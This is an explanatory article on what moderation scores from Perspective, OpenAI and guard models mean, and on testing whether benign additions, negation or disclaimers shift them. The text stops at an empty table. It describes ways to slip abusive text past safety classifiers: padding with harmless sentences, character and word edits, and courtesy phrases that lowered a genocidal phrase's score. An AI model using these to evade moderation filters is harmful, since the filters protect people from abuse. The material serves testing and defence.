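# How content moderation scores respond to harmless text edits

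## What a moderation score reports

Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service will allow. Large services receive far more text than people can read, so they pass much of it through programs called classifiers. A classifier gives each text a moderation score, usually between 0 and 1, for a category of harm such as harassment or hate. By convention, higher scores are worse. The standard tool in research has been Perspective, a free service opened in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

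Moderators use scores to decide what to hold back. Researchers also use them to measure how abusive a forum or a chatbot is, which assumes that the score tracks harm. If it does, adding a remark about the weather to an abusive comment should leave the score roughly unchanged, because all of the abuse is still there. Experiments can test whether real scores behave this way, but what to expect of them depends on what the score represents, and providers have defined that in more than one way.

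### From labels to a flag

To build a classifier, annotators first read example texts and mark each one against a definition. For Perspective, a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". In practice, though, Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone or for the expected departure alone, so the model learned a wider category than the definition given to users. OpenAI, which runs the other widely used free service, says in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that it uses real-world data with identifying details removed, expert annotation, and synthetic examples that it writes to fill gaps.

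The developer then adjusts the classifier until its outputs come close to the labels. A common method penalises each output *p* by −log *p* when the text carries the label and by −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. If the classifier cannot tell a group of texts apart, it gives them all the same *p*. When a fraction *q* of them carry the label, their average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore pushes the score towards the frequency of the label among similar texts. The formula does not include how bad a text is, so a death threat and a sneer count the same if both carry the label "toxic".

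The finished classifier returns one score per category. OpenAI's returns thirteen scores, for categories ranging from harassment to graphic violence. Perspective's categories include toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and a few others. The operator picks a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it is flagged.

Suppose a reader writes "Only a clown would let this referee near a whistle", and a classifier scores it 0.74 for toxicity. A local newspaper flags comments at 0.5, so it holds this one for a moderator. A football supporters' forum uses the same classifier with a threshold of 0.9 and publishes the comment. Neither has misused the score. If 0.74 is the probability that the comment breaks the rules, let *F* be the loss from stopping a harmless comment and *M* the loss from missing a bad one. Flagging has the lower expected loss when the probability exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*).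 A threshold of 0.5 suits an operator who finds the two mistakes equally bad, and 0.9 suits one who thinks wrongly stopping a comment is nine times worse. This formula requires a true probability, so an operator whose score only ranks texts has to find a threshold by testing different values on their own comments.

Real thresholds vary about as much as the invented ones. Coral Project, which makes commenting software for news sites, set 0.8 as the default for its Perspective plugin, while studies of social platforms have generally used thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. OpenAI supplies its own flag alongside the scores, and the threshold for that flag need not be near 0.5. In the developers' forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user reported an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, and another participant complained that OpenAI does not publish its thresholds.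 These are users' accounts, but if the first is accurate, it rules out a uniform threshold of 0.5. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them as automatic blocking decisions.

### What the providers say the number means

Perspective's makers have described its score in several ways. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the first model, described scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave. An early home page described the score as the percentage likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic. Read literally, that would be close to 100% for almost any text with a large enough audience. In a 2019 revision of the interface's technical definition, Google called the default output a probability score and explained it as the level of confidence in the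 label, with percentiles and raw model values as separate options. Guidance for developers was more specific, explaining a score of 0.8 as eight people in ten finding the comment toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* has the current, vaguer wording, which is that the models score a phrase on its "perceived impact" in a conversation.

Perspective's makers invited users to read the score as a probability, and at one point as a share of readers. Hartmann and colleagues reject both readings. They hold that the score does not correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how much annotators agree. They cite technical documentation from 2017 in which Jigsaw described normalising scores against a dataset that was half toxic. Hardly any real comment section has that mix, and this makes a large difference to the probability that a comment is toxic. Suppose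 a score of 0.8 is the correct probability on the balanced dataset, so the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds fall by a factor of 19, to 4 to 19, and the probability is about 17%. Jigsaw has since replaced its models, so the exact correction for a recent score is unknown, which is itself a reason not to read 0.8 as an 80% probability.

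Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective without letting users pin a version, so identical scores from different years may have come from different classifiers. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits.

Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February and offers no direct help with migration.

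OpenAI has changed its account too, in the opposite direction. Its older documentation, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, included a warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced a new model built on GPT-4o and said its calibrated scores more accurately represent the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policy. If scores are calibrated, about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 should carry the label. OpenAI's current guide includes neither the warning nor the claim about calibration, and defines each score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in the category.

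OpenAI thus endorses reading its scores as estimated probabilities, but developers mostly have to take the company's word that this is accurate. The accuracy figures OpenAI gives for the model are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are violations, recall is the share of violations that are flagged, and the area summarizes the trade-off between the two across all thresholds. The area depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, although a calibrated classifier's probabilities would then be badly wrong. A large area therefore shows that violations tend to get higher scores, but not that a text scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being a violation.

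The model that produced these figures has the date September 26, 2024 in its name. OpenAI still offered it in November 2026 and had not announced its retirement. The company's older text-only moderation models stopped working in October 2025. Developers who request "omni-moderation-latest" get the current version, and OpenAI warns them that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules relying on the scores may need recalibration. In 2024, OpenAI promised that scores would be significantly more consistent across future versions, but that promise has not yet been tested on a successor.

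The third kind of score comes from a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is an early example. The operator supplies a policy and a conversation, and the model generates a label as text. To do this, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. If "unsafe" gets 0.72 and "safe" gets 0.24, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens, software commonly drops the remainder and reports 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75.

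Of the three, this has the best formal claim to be called a probability, because the values over all possible tokens sum to one. But it is the probability that the model's next word will be "unsafe". Whether three quarters of the texts that score 0.75 are unsafe depends on how the developer made the model. Training on labelled examples moves the score towards label frequencies, by the same arithmetic as before. A general-purpose model that has only received instructions has had no such training for this task. The policy is also part of the input, so two operators with differently worded rules can get different scores for the same message. If the model writes out some reasoning before its verdict, the score is the probability of "unsafe" given that reasoning, and it will often be close to 0 or 1 even if the case was doubtful at the start. A developer's account of what "unsafe" covers does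 not establish what 0.75 means, because operators extract the score themselves. Unlike users of a hosted service, however, anyone who has downloaded a guard model's weights can keep using that exact version indefinitely.

### Four readings of one number

These descriptions refer to four different quantities. A score of 0.8 might be the probability that a label applies, the share of people who would object, the classifier's confidence, or the severity of the harm. The first three are easy to confuse because they often rise and fall together, though they can diverge.

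If the share of readers who find a comment offensive is 0.4, and its label records the majority verdict of a large panel, the probability that the comment is labeled "toxic" is close to zero. The share also depends on which readers are counted. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to call a random comment toxic. One score cannot represent both the share of all readers who object to a comment and the share among the readers it is aimed at.

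Confidence differs from both because it describes the classifier, which can be confident and wrong. Jigsaw's early evaluations found that the model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, apparently because of the identity term alone, even though no panel of reasonable readers had judged them toxic.

Severity is the odd one out, and two invented messages show why. One is "You really are an idiot." The other, from a stranger after an online quarrel, is "I know where you park at night." The first is certainly an insult and does little damage. The second may be a threat of violence or a clumsy attempt at something else, and a reader with only the text has no way to be sure. Plausible values, also invented, might look like this for a single category called "abusive":

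| Reading of the score | "You really are an idiot." | "I know where you park at night." |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the label applies | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Share of readers who would object | 95% | 50% |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Severity of the harm, from 0 to 10 | 1 | 9, if it is a threat |

In the first three rows, a classifier is right to score the insult higher than the possible threat. In the fourth row, the order reverses. A moderator who works through a queue from the highest score down will read the insult first. A moderator who instead multiplies probability by severity gets about 1 for the insult and about 4 for the possible threat, and will start with the threat. However, this moderator needs a separate source for the severity figure, because the score doesn't include it.

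Finer categories give a little information about severity. OpenAI has a separate category for harassment that includes violence or serious harm, so a high score there means that the text probably belongs to a more serious class. That severity comes from the category's definition, and the score still measures how likely the text is to fit it. This category also has the lowest area under the precision-recall curve that OpenAI reports, 0.637 compared with 0.832 for harassment in general, though rare categories tend to do worse on this measure regardless of the classifier's quality.

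A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Amazon's cloud service returns a "severity score" from its content filters, in steps of 0.2, but AWS's *Score definitions* defines it as the strength of the match with the filter's criteria, which is closer to confidence. Jigsaw released a separate dataset to study severity, and Das, Saha and Das (2022) used it to test models on severity in *Which One Is More Toxic?*.

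## When an innocuous addition should leave a score unchanged

Suppose a classifier scores "You really are an idiot." at 0.80, and scores the same comment with "The trains are running late today." added to the end at 0.55. The second score looks like a mistake, but the classifier could be breaking any of several rules, and those rules can require different scores when the added words are more relevant to the comment than a remark about trains.

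### Four properties

*s*(*x*) is the score of a text *x*, and *x* + *b* is the same text with an addition *b* at the start, at the end or in the middle.

A moderation score *s* is invariant if adding harmless text changes it by no more than a small tolerance *ε*, say 0.03, that the tester fixes in advance. Formally, |*s*(*x* + *b*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every benign addition *b* to a text *x*.

Additive monotonicity means that *s*(*x* + *b*) ≥ *s*(*x*) for every addition, benign or not. Adding text never lowers the score.

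One-directional response means that as benign sentences are added to a text one at a time, the score never rises at one step and falls at another. If *x*₁ is the text *x* with one benign sentence added, *x*₂ is *x*₁ with another added, and so on, then either *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*(*x*₁) ≥ *s*(*x*₂) ≥ … or *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x*₁) ≤ *s*(*x*₂) ≤ … throughout the series. The total change in the score may still be large.

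Severity ordering means that if a text *x* is more harmful than another text *y*, then *s*(*x*) > *s*(*y*). To check this, a tester needs people to judge how harmful the texts are without seeing the scores.

Four hypothetical classifiers show how the rules about additions differ. Each scores the same insult alone, then followed by one, two and three harmless sentences.

| Classifier | Alone | One | Two | Three | Within 0.03 of the start | Never falls | One direction |
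|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | yes | no | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.44 | no | no | yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | no | yes | yes |
| D | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 | no | no | no |

Padding lowers Classifier B's score by almost half, but the direction of each change is predictable because the score only falls. Classifier D's score drops partway through but ends higher than it began, so a tester who compared only the first and last texts would miss the drop. A score that never falls when text is added must move in one direction, as C's does, but a score can also move in one direction by falling, as B's does. The tolerance for invariance has to be measured from the original text. If it were measured from the previous step, ten harmless sentences could lower the score by 0.30 without breaking the rule.

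A classifier can follow all three rules about additions without ranking texts by severity. For example, it could give every text a score of 0.50. Small score changes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a threat scores 0.78 and a milder insult scores 0.74. If adding a friendly greeting lowers the threat's score to 0.72, the threat now ranks below the insult, but a test that allows changes of up to 0.10 would still pass.

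Guard models often return only a label, so researchers need a version of invariance for labels. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) requires a guard model to give a user's query the same label with and without a set of benign documents from a search system. This rule is coarser than comparing scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it allows a score to fall from 0.99 to 0.51 but counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a label flip.

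### The argument that the score must not fall

The argument that the classifier erred when its score dropped from 0.80 to 0.55 has three premises: the insult is still in the text, the remark about trains does not alter the insult's meaning or effect, and the score measures the harm of the insult. If all three hold, the harm is unchanged, so either a lower or a higher score would be an error. The argument therefore supports invariance under benign additions. Additive monotonicity requires more, because it also covers additions that change the harm.

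Software can check that the insult is still there by comparing strings, but this check isn't conclusive. Because Perspective had a limit of 501 characters, the model might not have processed every passage in a comment. Inserting "not" into "You are an idiot" also removes the accusation without deleting any of the original words.

Only readers can settle whether an addition changes a text's meaning or effect, but sometimes the answer is easy. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), published the day after Perspective's launch, reported one such example, picked by a journalist. A short phrase calling for the gassing of Jews scored 0.29, but it scored 0.07 with "Please" before it and "Thank you" after it. Courtesy does not soften that demand, so the score should not have fallen, and 0.29 was already too low.

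The remaining premise, that the score measures the harm of the passage, is a decision about what the score is for. She et al. make that decision openly for general-purpose guard models, holding that the judgement should depend on the harm in a user's query or a model's response and not on benign retrieved documents. The premise is doubtful for Perspective. If its score is the share of readers who would object, those readers are responding to the whole comment, including whatever its writer added.

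Moderation policies differ on whether an innocuous addition should change a score. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests models against several criteria. Under one, a brief or incidental mention of something sensitive is safe, but a mention that dominates the text is unsafe. Under another, a text is unsafe only if it gives explicit, actionable details of a harmful procedure. Adding ten paragraphs of pleasantries could properly change the verdict under the first criterion, but is irrelevant under the second because the details are just as usable as before.

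### Six additions

Praise for someone else should not lower an insult's score. In "You really are an idiot. Your sister, on the other hand, is brilliant," the second sentence compliments the sister and does nothing for the person insulted. The comparison may even make the insult sting more.

**Quoting a slur to condemn it.** Writing "Someone wrote that word on Amir's locker, and whoever did it should be ashamed" is different from shouting the word at Amir, even if the writer spells it out. Philosophers call this the difference between mentioning a word and using it. A hate score should be much lower for the condemnation, but classifiers have often failed to make the distinction. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech classifiers on short sentences, including 173 that quote a hateful statement to denounce it. Perspective classified only 15.6% of those correctly.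 *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower error rate on replies to hate speech written by human experts, 20% of which Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged. Part of the gap may be because the expert replies shared only about three or four consecutive words with the statements they answered, whereas the quotation takes up much of the text in HateCheck's short sentences.

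A lower score for hate need not mean a lower score for toxicity, because people who denounce hate are often rude. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) checked whether quoted slurs explained the high toxicity scores of replies that denounce hate. Removing quotations and replacing the slurs with "person" made no qualitative difference.

When "only joking" follows a threat, it could be true, or it could be a way to deliver the threat while keeping an excuse. The recipient usually cannot tell which and may be just as frightened, so a score for the effect on the recipient should move little. A score for the writer's intent may fall, by an amount that depends on how honest such disclaimers usually are. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because their interviewees, one of whom called it "a value judgment thing", disagreed about when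 a joke is hateful.

Adding a disclaimer to a threat should not lower its score. "This is not a threat, but I know where you park at night" is still a threat, and many readers will find it more sinister because of the denial. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies a similar principle when grading language models' answers. A refusal must decline the request and also withhold the harmful information, so an opening disclaimer is not enough. A denial should lower the score when it negates the insult itself, as in "I never called you an idiot."

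Adding a fictional frame should lower a score for threats when it means that no real person is being threatened, as when a detective in a novel tells a suspect "I know where you park at night". The score should not fall if the suspect has the name and job of the writer's actual colleague. It should also stay the same when the harm lies in the information itself, because a working procedure for something dangerous still works when a character recites it.

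Suppose someone writes three warm pages to a relative, with one vicious sentence about her weight in the middle. She may remember that sentence for years, but many people asked whether the letter as a whole is abusive would reasonably say no. Whether the warm pages should lower the score depends almost entirely on whether the operator wants to score the whole letter or the worst thing in it.

### The case for letting the score fall

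The long letter most clearly shows why someone might defend a falling score. Suppose the score estimates the share of readers who would object to the whole text. If 95% would object to the sentence about weight on its own and 60% would object to the letter, the score should fall from 0.95 to 0.60. A score that stayed at 0.95 would overstate readers' objections by 35 percentage points. If an operator dislikes this result, the classifier isn't at fault, and the operator needs a different quantity, such as the highest score of any single sentence.

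Suppose that half of all messages like "I'm going to kill you for this", sent after an online game, come from people who mean it, and that 5% of those people add "only joking", compared with 20% of the people who really are joking. The odds that a message is serious start at 1 to 1. The disclaimer multiplies them by 5/20, giving 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.20. A classifier whose score stayed at 0.50 would not reflect this evidence. However, the reduction depends on the two groups adding the disclaimer at different rates. If people who mean their threats began to add "only joking" as often as everyone else, the factor would become 20/20 and the probability would return to 0.50.

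This argument correctly shows that not every fall in a score is a fault, but it doesn't excuse the classifier that marked down an insult because of a remark about trains. The right change in score depends on how informative the addition is *given the text it joins*. On a hypothetical site, 10% of all comments might be toxic, but only 2% of comments containing "thank you" might be. Thanks would then be good evidence of civility across the site. But among comments containing "You really are an idiot", 97% might be toxic with or without thanks, because the insult is already such strong evidence of toxicity. If adding "thank you" to one of these comments lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.60, the classifier is applying the site-wide association where it doesn't hold.

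A harmless addition should change a score most when the original text is ambiguous. "I know where you park at night" could be a threat, but adding "so I'll leave your umbrella on the windscreen" makes it a favour, and the score should drop sharply. Adding the same offer to "You really are an idiot" leaves the insult intact, so the score should change little.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

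Adding a sentence that is harmless on its own can make a text more threatening. Parents tell each other things like "Your daughter's school finishes at three" every day, but the sentence is menacing after "I know where you park at night." A filter that tested each sentence separately could pass both. A tester who had listed the school sentence as a benign addition would expect the score to stay the same when it should rise.

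An addition is benign only if it is harmless alone and leaves the meaning and effect of the original text unchanged. The second condition depends on both texts, so a tester has to check it for each pair. The reliable way to do this is to have people label the combined text from scratch.

Röttger and colleagues offer a model for doing this, although they were validating test sentences, not additions. Five trained annotators labelled each of their 3,901 sentences. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped those sentences and all others built from the same templates, 173 in total. For queries, She and colleagues started with ones that were harmful by construction and assumed that they stayed harmful after encyclopedia passages were added, which is reasonable for most such passages. Judgements of chatbot responses had no labels to carry over,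 so the team labelled a sample of 150 flips by hand.

With fresh labels, a tester can separate the proper part of a change from the rest. Let *q*(*x*) be the quantity that the score should estimate, for instance the share of readers who object. The unwarranted change is

[*s*(*x* + *b*) − *s*(*x*)] − [*q*(*x* + *b*) − *q*(*x*)].

If a moderation score is read as the share of readers who would object to a text, an addition is benign when it leaves that share unchanged. If an addition lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.35 while the share falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the score drops by 0.50 and the share by 0.20. The remaining 0.30 of the drop in the score is the classifier's error.

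Two studies of conversational context give a rough idea of how often relabelling a comment after an addition would change its label, although they showed raters the preceding post in a thread and did not add words to the comment itself. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), context changed the perceived toxicity of 13 out of 250 comments (5.2%) from Wikipedia's discussion pages, raising it for some and lowering it for others. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared the share of raters who called a post toxic with and without the preceding post. The share was usually the same, and where it differed, context mostly made the post seem less toxic. Given these results, expecting an unchanged score seems a sensible default, but there are enough exceptions that nobody should assume it for a particular addition.

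### Negation

The word "not" is harmless on its own, but it can reverse the meaning of nearly any sentence. Röttger and colleagues include non-hateful sentences that say no member of a group deserves to die, and hateful ones that say a group's lives do not matter. In the second kind, adding "not" turns an unobjectionable statement into a hateful one. Perspective classified 96.4% of the hateful negations correctly and 3.8% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, had nearly the reverse, with 2.9% and 96.2%, but it also missed most plain hate speech. A test needs both kinds of negation because a classifier that hardly ever flags anything will do well on the harmless ones.

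The earliest evidence about scores, as opposed to labels, comes from *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), which negated nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration page. Adding "not" before "a moron" lowered the score of "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" from 0.80 to 0.65, the largest fall. The other scores fell by 0.06 to 0.12, and no negated phrase scored below 0.65. A test of additive monotonicity would record all nine as violations because the scores fell, even though they should have fallen much further.

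MIT Technology Review tried negations that made the meaning worse. "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" scored 0.79, but adding "not" before "a terrorist threat", which turns the sentence into an accusation against most Muslims, lowered the score to 0.60. Adding "not" also lowered the score of "Hitler was an anti-Semite" from 0.70 to 0.53 and that of "Jews are human" from 0.72 to 0.64. Across both sources, negation lowered the score in all twelve pairs, whether it removed an insult or created one. Twelve hand-picked pairs prove little about a model that Jigsaw has long since replaced, but the results are what one would expect if "not" slightly lowered the score regardless of the words around it.

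In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) try to correct Perspective's handling of negation with separate software. The software splits a comment into negated and other segments, gets a toxicity score for each, and replaces a negated segment's score *t* with 1 − *t*. It then averages the scores, weighting each by the number of words in its segment. One of the 2017 phrases ends "If you think differently you are not an idiot." The segment "not an idiot" scored 0.932, which the software changed to 0.068. The score for the whole comment fell from 0.80 to 0.107.

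The formula borrows from logic, where NOT turns true into false. But if *t* is the probability that a phrase is toxic, 1 − *t* is the probability that the same phrase is not toxic, rather than the probability that the opposite phrase is toxic. The comment above also contains "not changing", which scored 0.034 and would have become 0.966. To prevent this, Alexiou and Mertoguno reverse only segments that score above 0.5. The reversal can then only lower a segment's score, so it cannot detect a harmless phrase that "not" has made hateful.

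Their headline comparison also assumes that negation makes a comment non-toxic. Alexiou and Mertoguno inserted "not" before the most toxic words in existing comments, giving test sets of 382 and 418, and counted every resulting comment as non-toxic. Perspective classified about 0.3% of them as non-toxic, roughly one comment in each set, while the two best versions of the correction classified 82% to 87% that way. But the paper reports no human labels for the altered comments, and it acknowledges that many highly toxic words could remain in a comment after the procedure had negated the most influential ones. Perspective was therefore probably right about some of the comments counted as its errors, and the correction was probably wrong about some counted as its successes. A program that gave a toxicity score of zero to any text containing "not" would have been marked 100% correct. The age of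 the Perspective model is also uncertain, since the paper is from 2026 but its dated web references were last accessed in April 2022. The results support the 2017 finding that Perspective's scores stayed high after negation, but they don't show how often the scores should have fallen.

The language models behind guard models can also mishandle "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two possible next words each model preferred. The models preferred the correct word 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Negation moved the preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases, but as with the nine phrases from 2017, the shift was often too small. The researchers traced part of the problem to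 late processing stages that promote words associated with the negated term. Disabling these stages raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

Newer and larger models still have the problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions they had already answered correctly, but with a negation added, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. People rarely ask such questions, so a model may sometimes be treating the "not" as a slip, and naming capitals is very different from judging abuse. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested ethical judgements, which are closer to judging abuse. The open models it tested endorsed an action 29% of the time when told that someone *should* do it. When told that someone should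 *not* do it, as in "They should NOT rob the store", they disagreed 80% of the time, which amounts to endorsing the action. Commercial models did much better.

None of these experiments measured a moderation score, so they don't show how a particular guard model will rate "You are not an idiot". Yoon and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat an answer under negation the more confident they had originally been in it. If guard models behave the same way, negation will most often fail to lower the score of phrases that score highest without it, so an operator could test those phrases first.

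## How to test a score's response to edits

An operator who tests a classifier on "You are not an idiot" has no correct score to compare the result with. People can agree that a comment is abusive without being able to say whether it should score 0.80 or 0.85, but they can still say how two scores should be related. For example, an insult followed by a remark about trains should score about the same as the insult alone.

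Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to confirm that a reported distance of 34 is the shortest. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If it returns 31, at least one answer is wrong.

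The tester checks a rule called a metamorphic relation, which has a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. For invariance, the condition is that the two texts are identical except for a benign addition to one of them, and the requirement is that their scores differ by no more than the tolerance. The tester doesn't need to know the correct scores to check this, so they can use any number of unlabelled comments.

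A program can satisfy a relation by giving two wrong answers, and it can violate one because the edit was bad. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often each happens. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using tasks such as question answering for which they had the correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. In another 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The researchers checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

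### CheckList and HateCheck

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted metamorphic testing to language classifiers in a method called CheckList. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after an edit that should not matter, such as changing the city in a complaint to an airline. A directional test checks that an edit moves the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. CheckList also includes "minimum functionality tests", which are simple sentences with known labels.

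In the directional tests, the researchers added plainly positive sentences, such as "You are extraordinary", to tweets addressed to airlines. Microsoft's sentiment score became less positive by more than 0.1 in 12.6% of cases, and Google's in 12.4%. When they added insults such as "You are lame", Google's score became more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's. These services date from 2019 and 2020 and score sentiment rather than harm, but the added sentences were very clear. Microsoft's team, which already tested its product extensively, tried CheckList for about five hours and found many bugs it had not known about.

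A case fails CheckList's invariance test only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. As in any test of labels, a moderation score could fall a long way and still pass if it stayed above the threshold. This rule is sensible for a user who cares only about labels and wants to ignore trivial flips. Testing a score as a measure of harm requires dropping the label condition.

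HateCheck, a set of test sentences by Röttger and colleagues, is closer to CheckList's minimum functionality tests. It has 29 functional tests, each for one kind of hateful or non-hateful sentence, and every sentence in a test has the same correct label. In December 2020, the researchers used a cutoff of 50% to turn Perspective's score for identity attacks into a label, which was correct for 89.5% of the hateful sentences and 48.2% of the non-hateful ones.

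These figures come from checking each score separately, although HateCheck's sentences would also allow comparisons between scores. The researchers wrote each non-hateful sentence by minimally changing a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A directional test would require the hateful sentence to score higher. If a classifier gave the hateful sentence 0.95 and the non-hateful one 0.70, HateCheck would count the second score as an error even though the order is right. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would both count as correct, though the difference might be noise. Perspective's poor result on the non-hateful sentences therefore does not show whether it scored them below their hateful counterparts.

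HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, too short to test insults in long messages. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten more languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25.

### Metamorphic tests of moderation software

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply metamorphic testing to moderation software. To find realistic edits, the researchers had three annotators read 2,000 English and Chinese messages from existing collections. The annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and thought that the writers of 121 of those had altered them on purpose to get past moderation. The researchers derived eleven relations from these 121 messages. In six, the edit changes characters; in four, it changes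 words; and in one, it adds harmless sentences around the toxic one. All eleven require the edited text to keep its "toxic" label.

That requirement is fair only if the edited texts are still toxic. The researchers had two annotators rate the toxicity of 1,100 edited texts, 100 for each kind of edit, without seeing the originals alongside. The average rating was 4.51 out of 5, and agreement between the annotators was high. Many studies of edited text check less carefully than this, but a set of texts with a high average rating can still include some that are no longer toxic. For example, the average would be about 4.5 if five out of six texts were rated 5 and the sixth was rated 2. If the low-rated texts came mostly from one kind of edit, the measured error rate for that kind would be too high.

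The team tested Perspective, the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models. The error-finding rate is the share of edited texts that a system labelled non-toxic. The highest rates were 83.9% for Perspective, 51% for Baidu (52.2% in one entry of the detailed results), 82.5% for Huawei and 91.2% for the academic models. Perspective's rate on abusive texts ranged from 19.4% to 83.9%, depending on the edit.

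The relation about harmless sentences bears most directly on benign additions. For each dataset, the researchers drew ten sentences from its non-toxic texts and placed them before or after toxic texts. Perspective then missed 41.7% of the abusive texts it had previously flagged, Baidu missed 24.7%, the academic model for abuse missed 4.6%, and Huawei missed none. So not every classifier responds strongly to harmless additions, at least when they are as simple as these.

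The researchers edited only texts that the system under test had already flagged, so they could observe flips from unsafe to safe but not the reverse. This selection also inflates the error rate. Some texts score above the threshold because of a quirk in their wording, and almost any edit will drop some of them below it. The published rates don't show how far any score fell.

Wang and colleagues then retrained a model of their own, adding to its training data 300 edited texts that had fooled it. Its error-finding rates fell to between 0% and 5.9%, and its accuracy on unedited texts barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. However, all 300 texts were toxic, so the model could have learned to treat the edits themselves as a sign of toxicity. A tester could check for this by making the same edits to harmless comments, since accuracy on unedited texts would not reveal it.

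### Newer test suites

Researchers have since extended this kind of testing to other media, including audio (*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, 2025), and have written new test suites for guard models. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes SafePyramid, which tests whether a model can identify violations of stated safety requirements, and TraceSafe, which tests whether it can detect risks in the record of an AI agent's actions over many steps. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites suites including Soft-HateBench, which covers hostility that complies with the letter of a policy. These suites widen the range of harms a model has to recognise, but a model could recognise all of them and still give a lower score when someone adds a harmless remark about trains.

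*TestifAI* (2026) comes closer to measuring steadiness. It treats edits that preserve a label as metamorphic relations, measures robustness on each test, and averages the results over a suite. A high average can still include a test that always fails. If nine tests pass every time and one fails every time, the average is 90%.

The relations best suited to scores come from research on sentiment. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers. In one of these relations, a tester adds the same random sentence to two texts, and the more positive text should remain the more positive. In two others, the tester adds positive or negative sentences one at a time, and the sentiment should shift gradually in that direction. None of these three was among the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues ran. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents their open-source tool, which still had 36 relations.

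### Measuring the change

Suppose a tester adds four harmless sentences to an abusive comment, one at a time, and uses a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Harmless sentences added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
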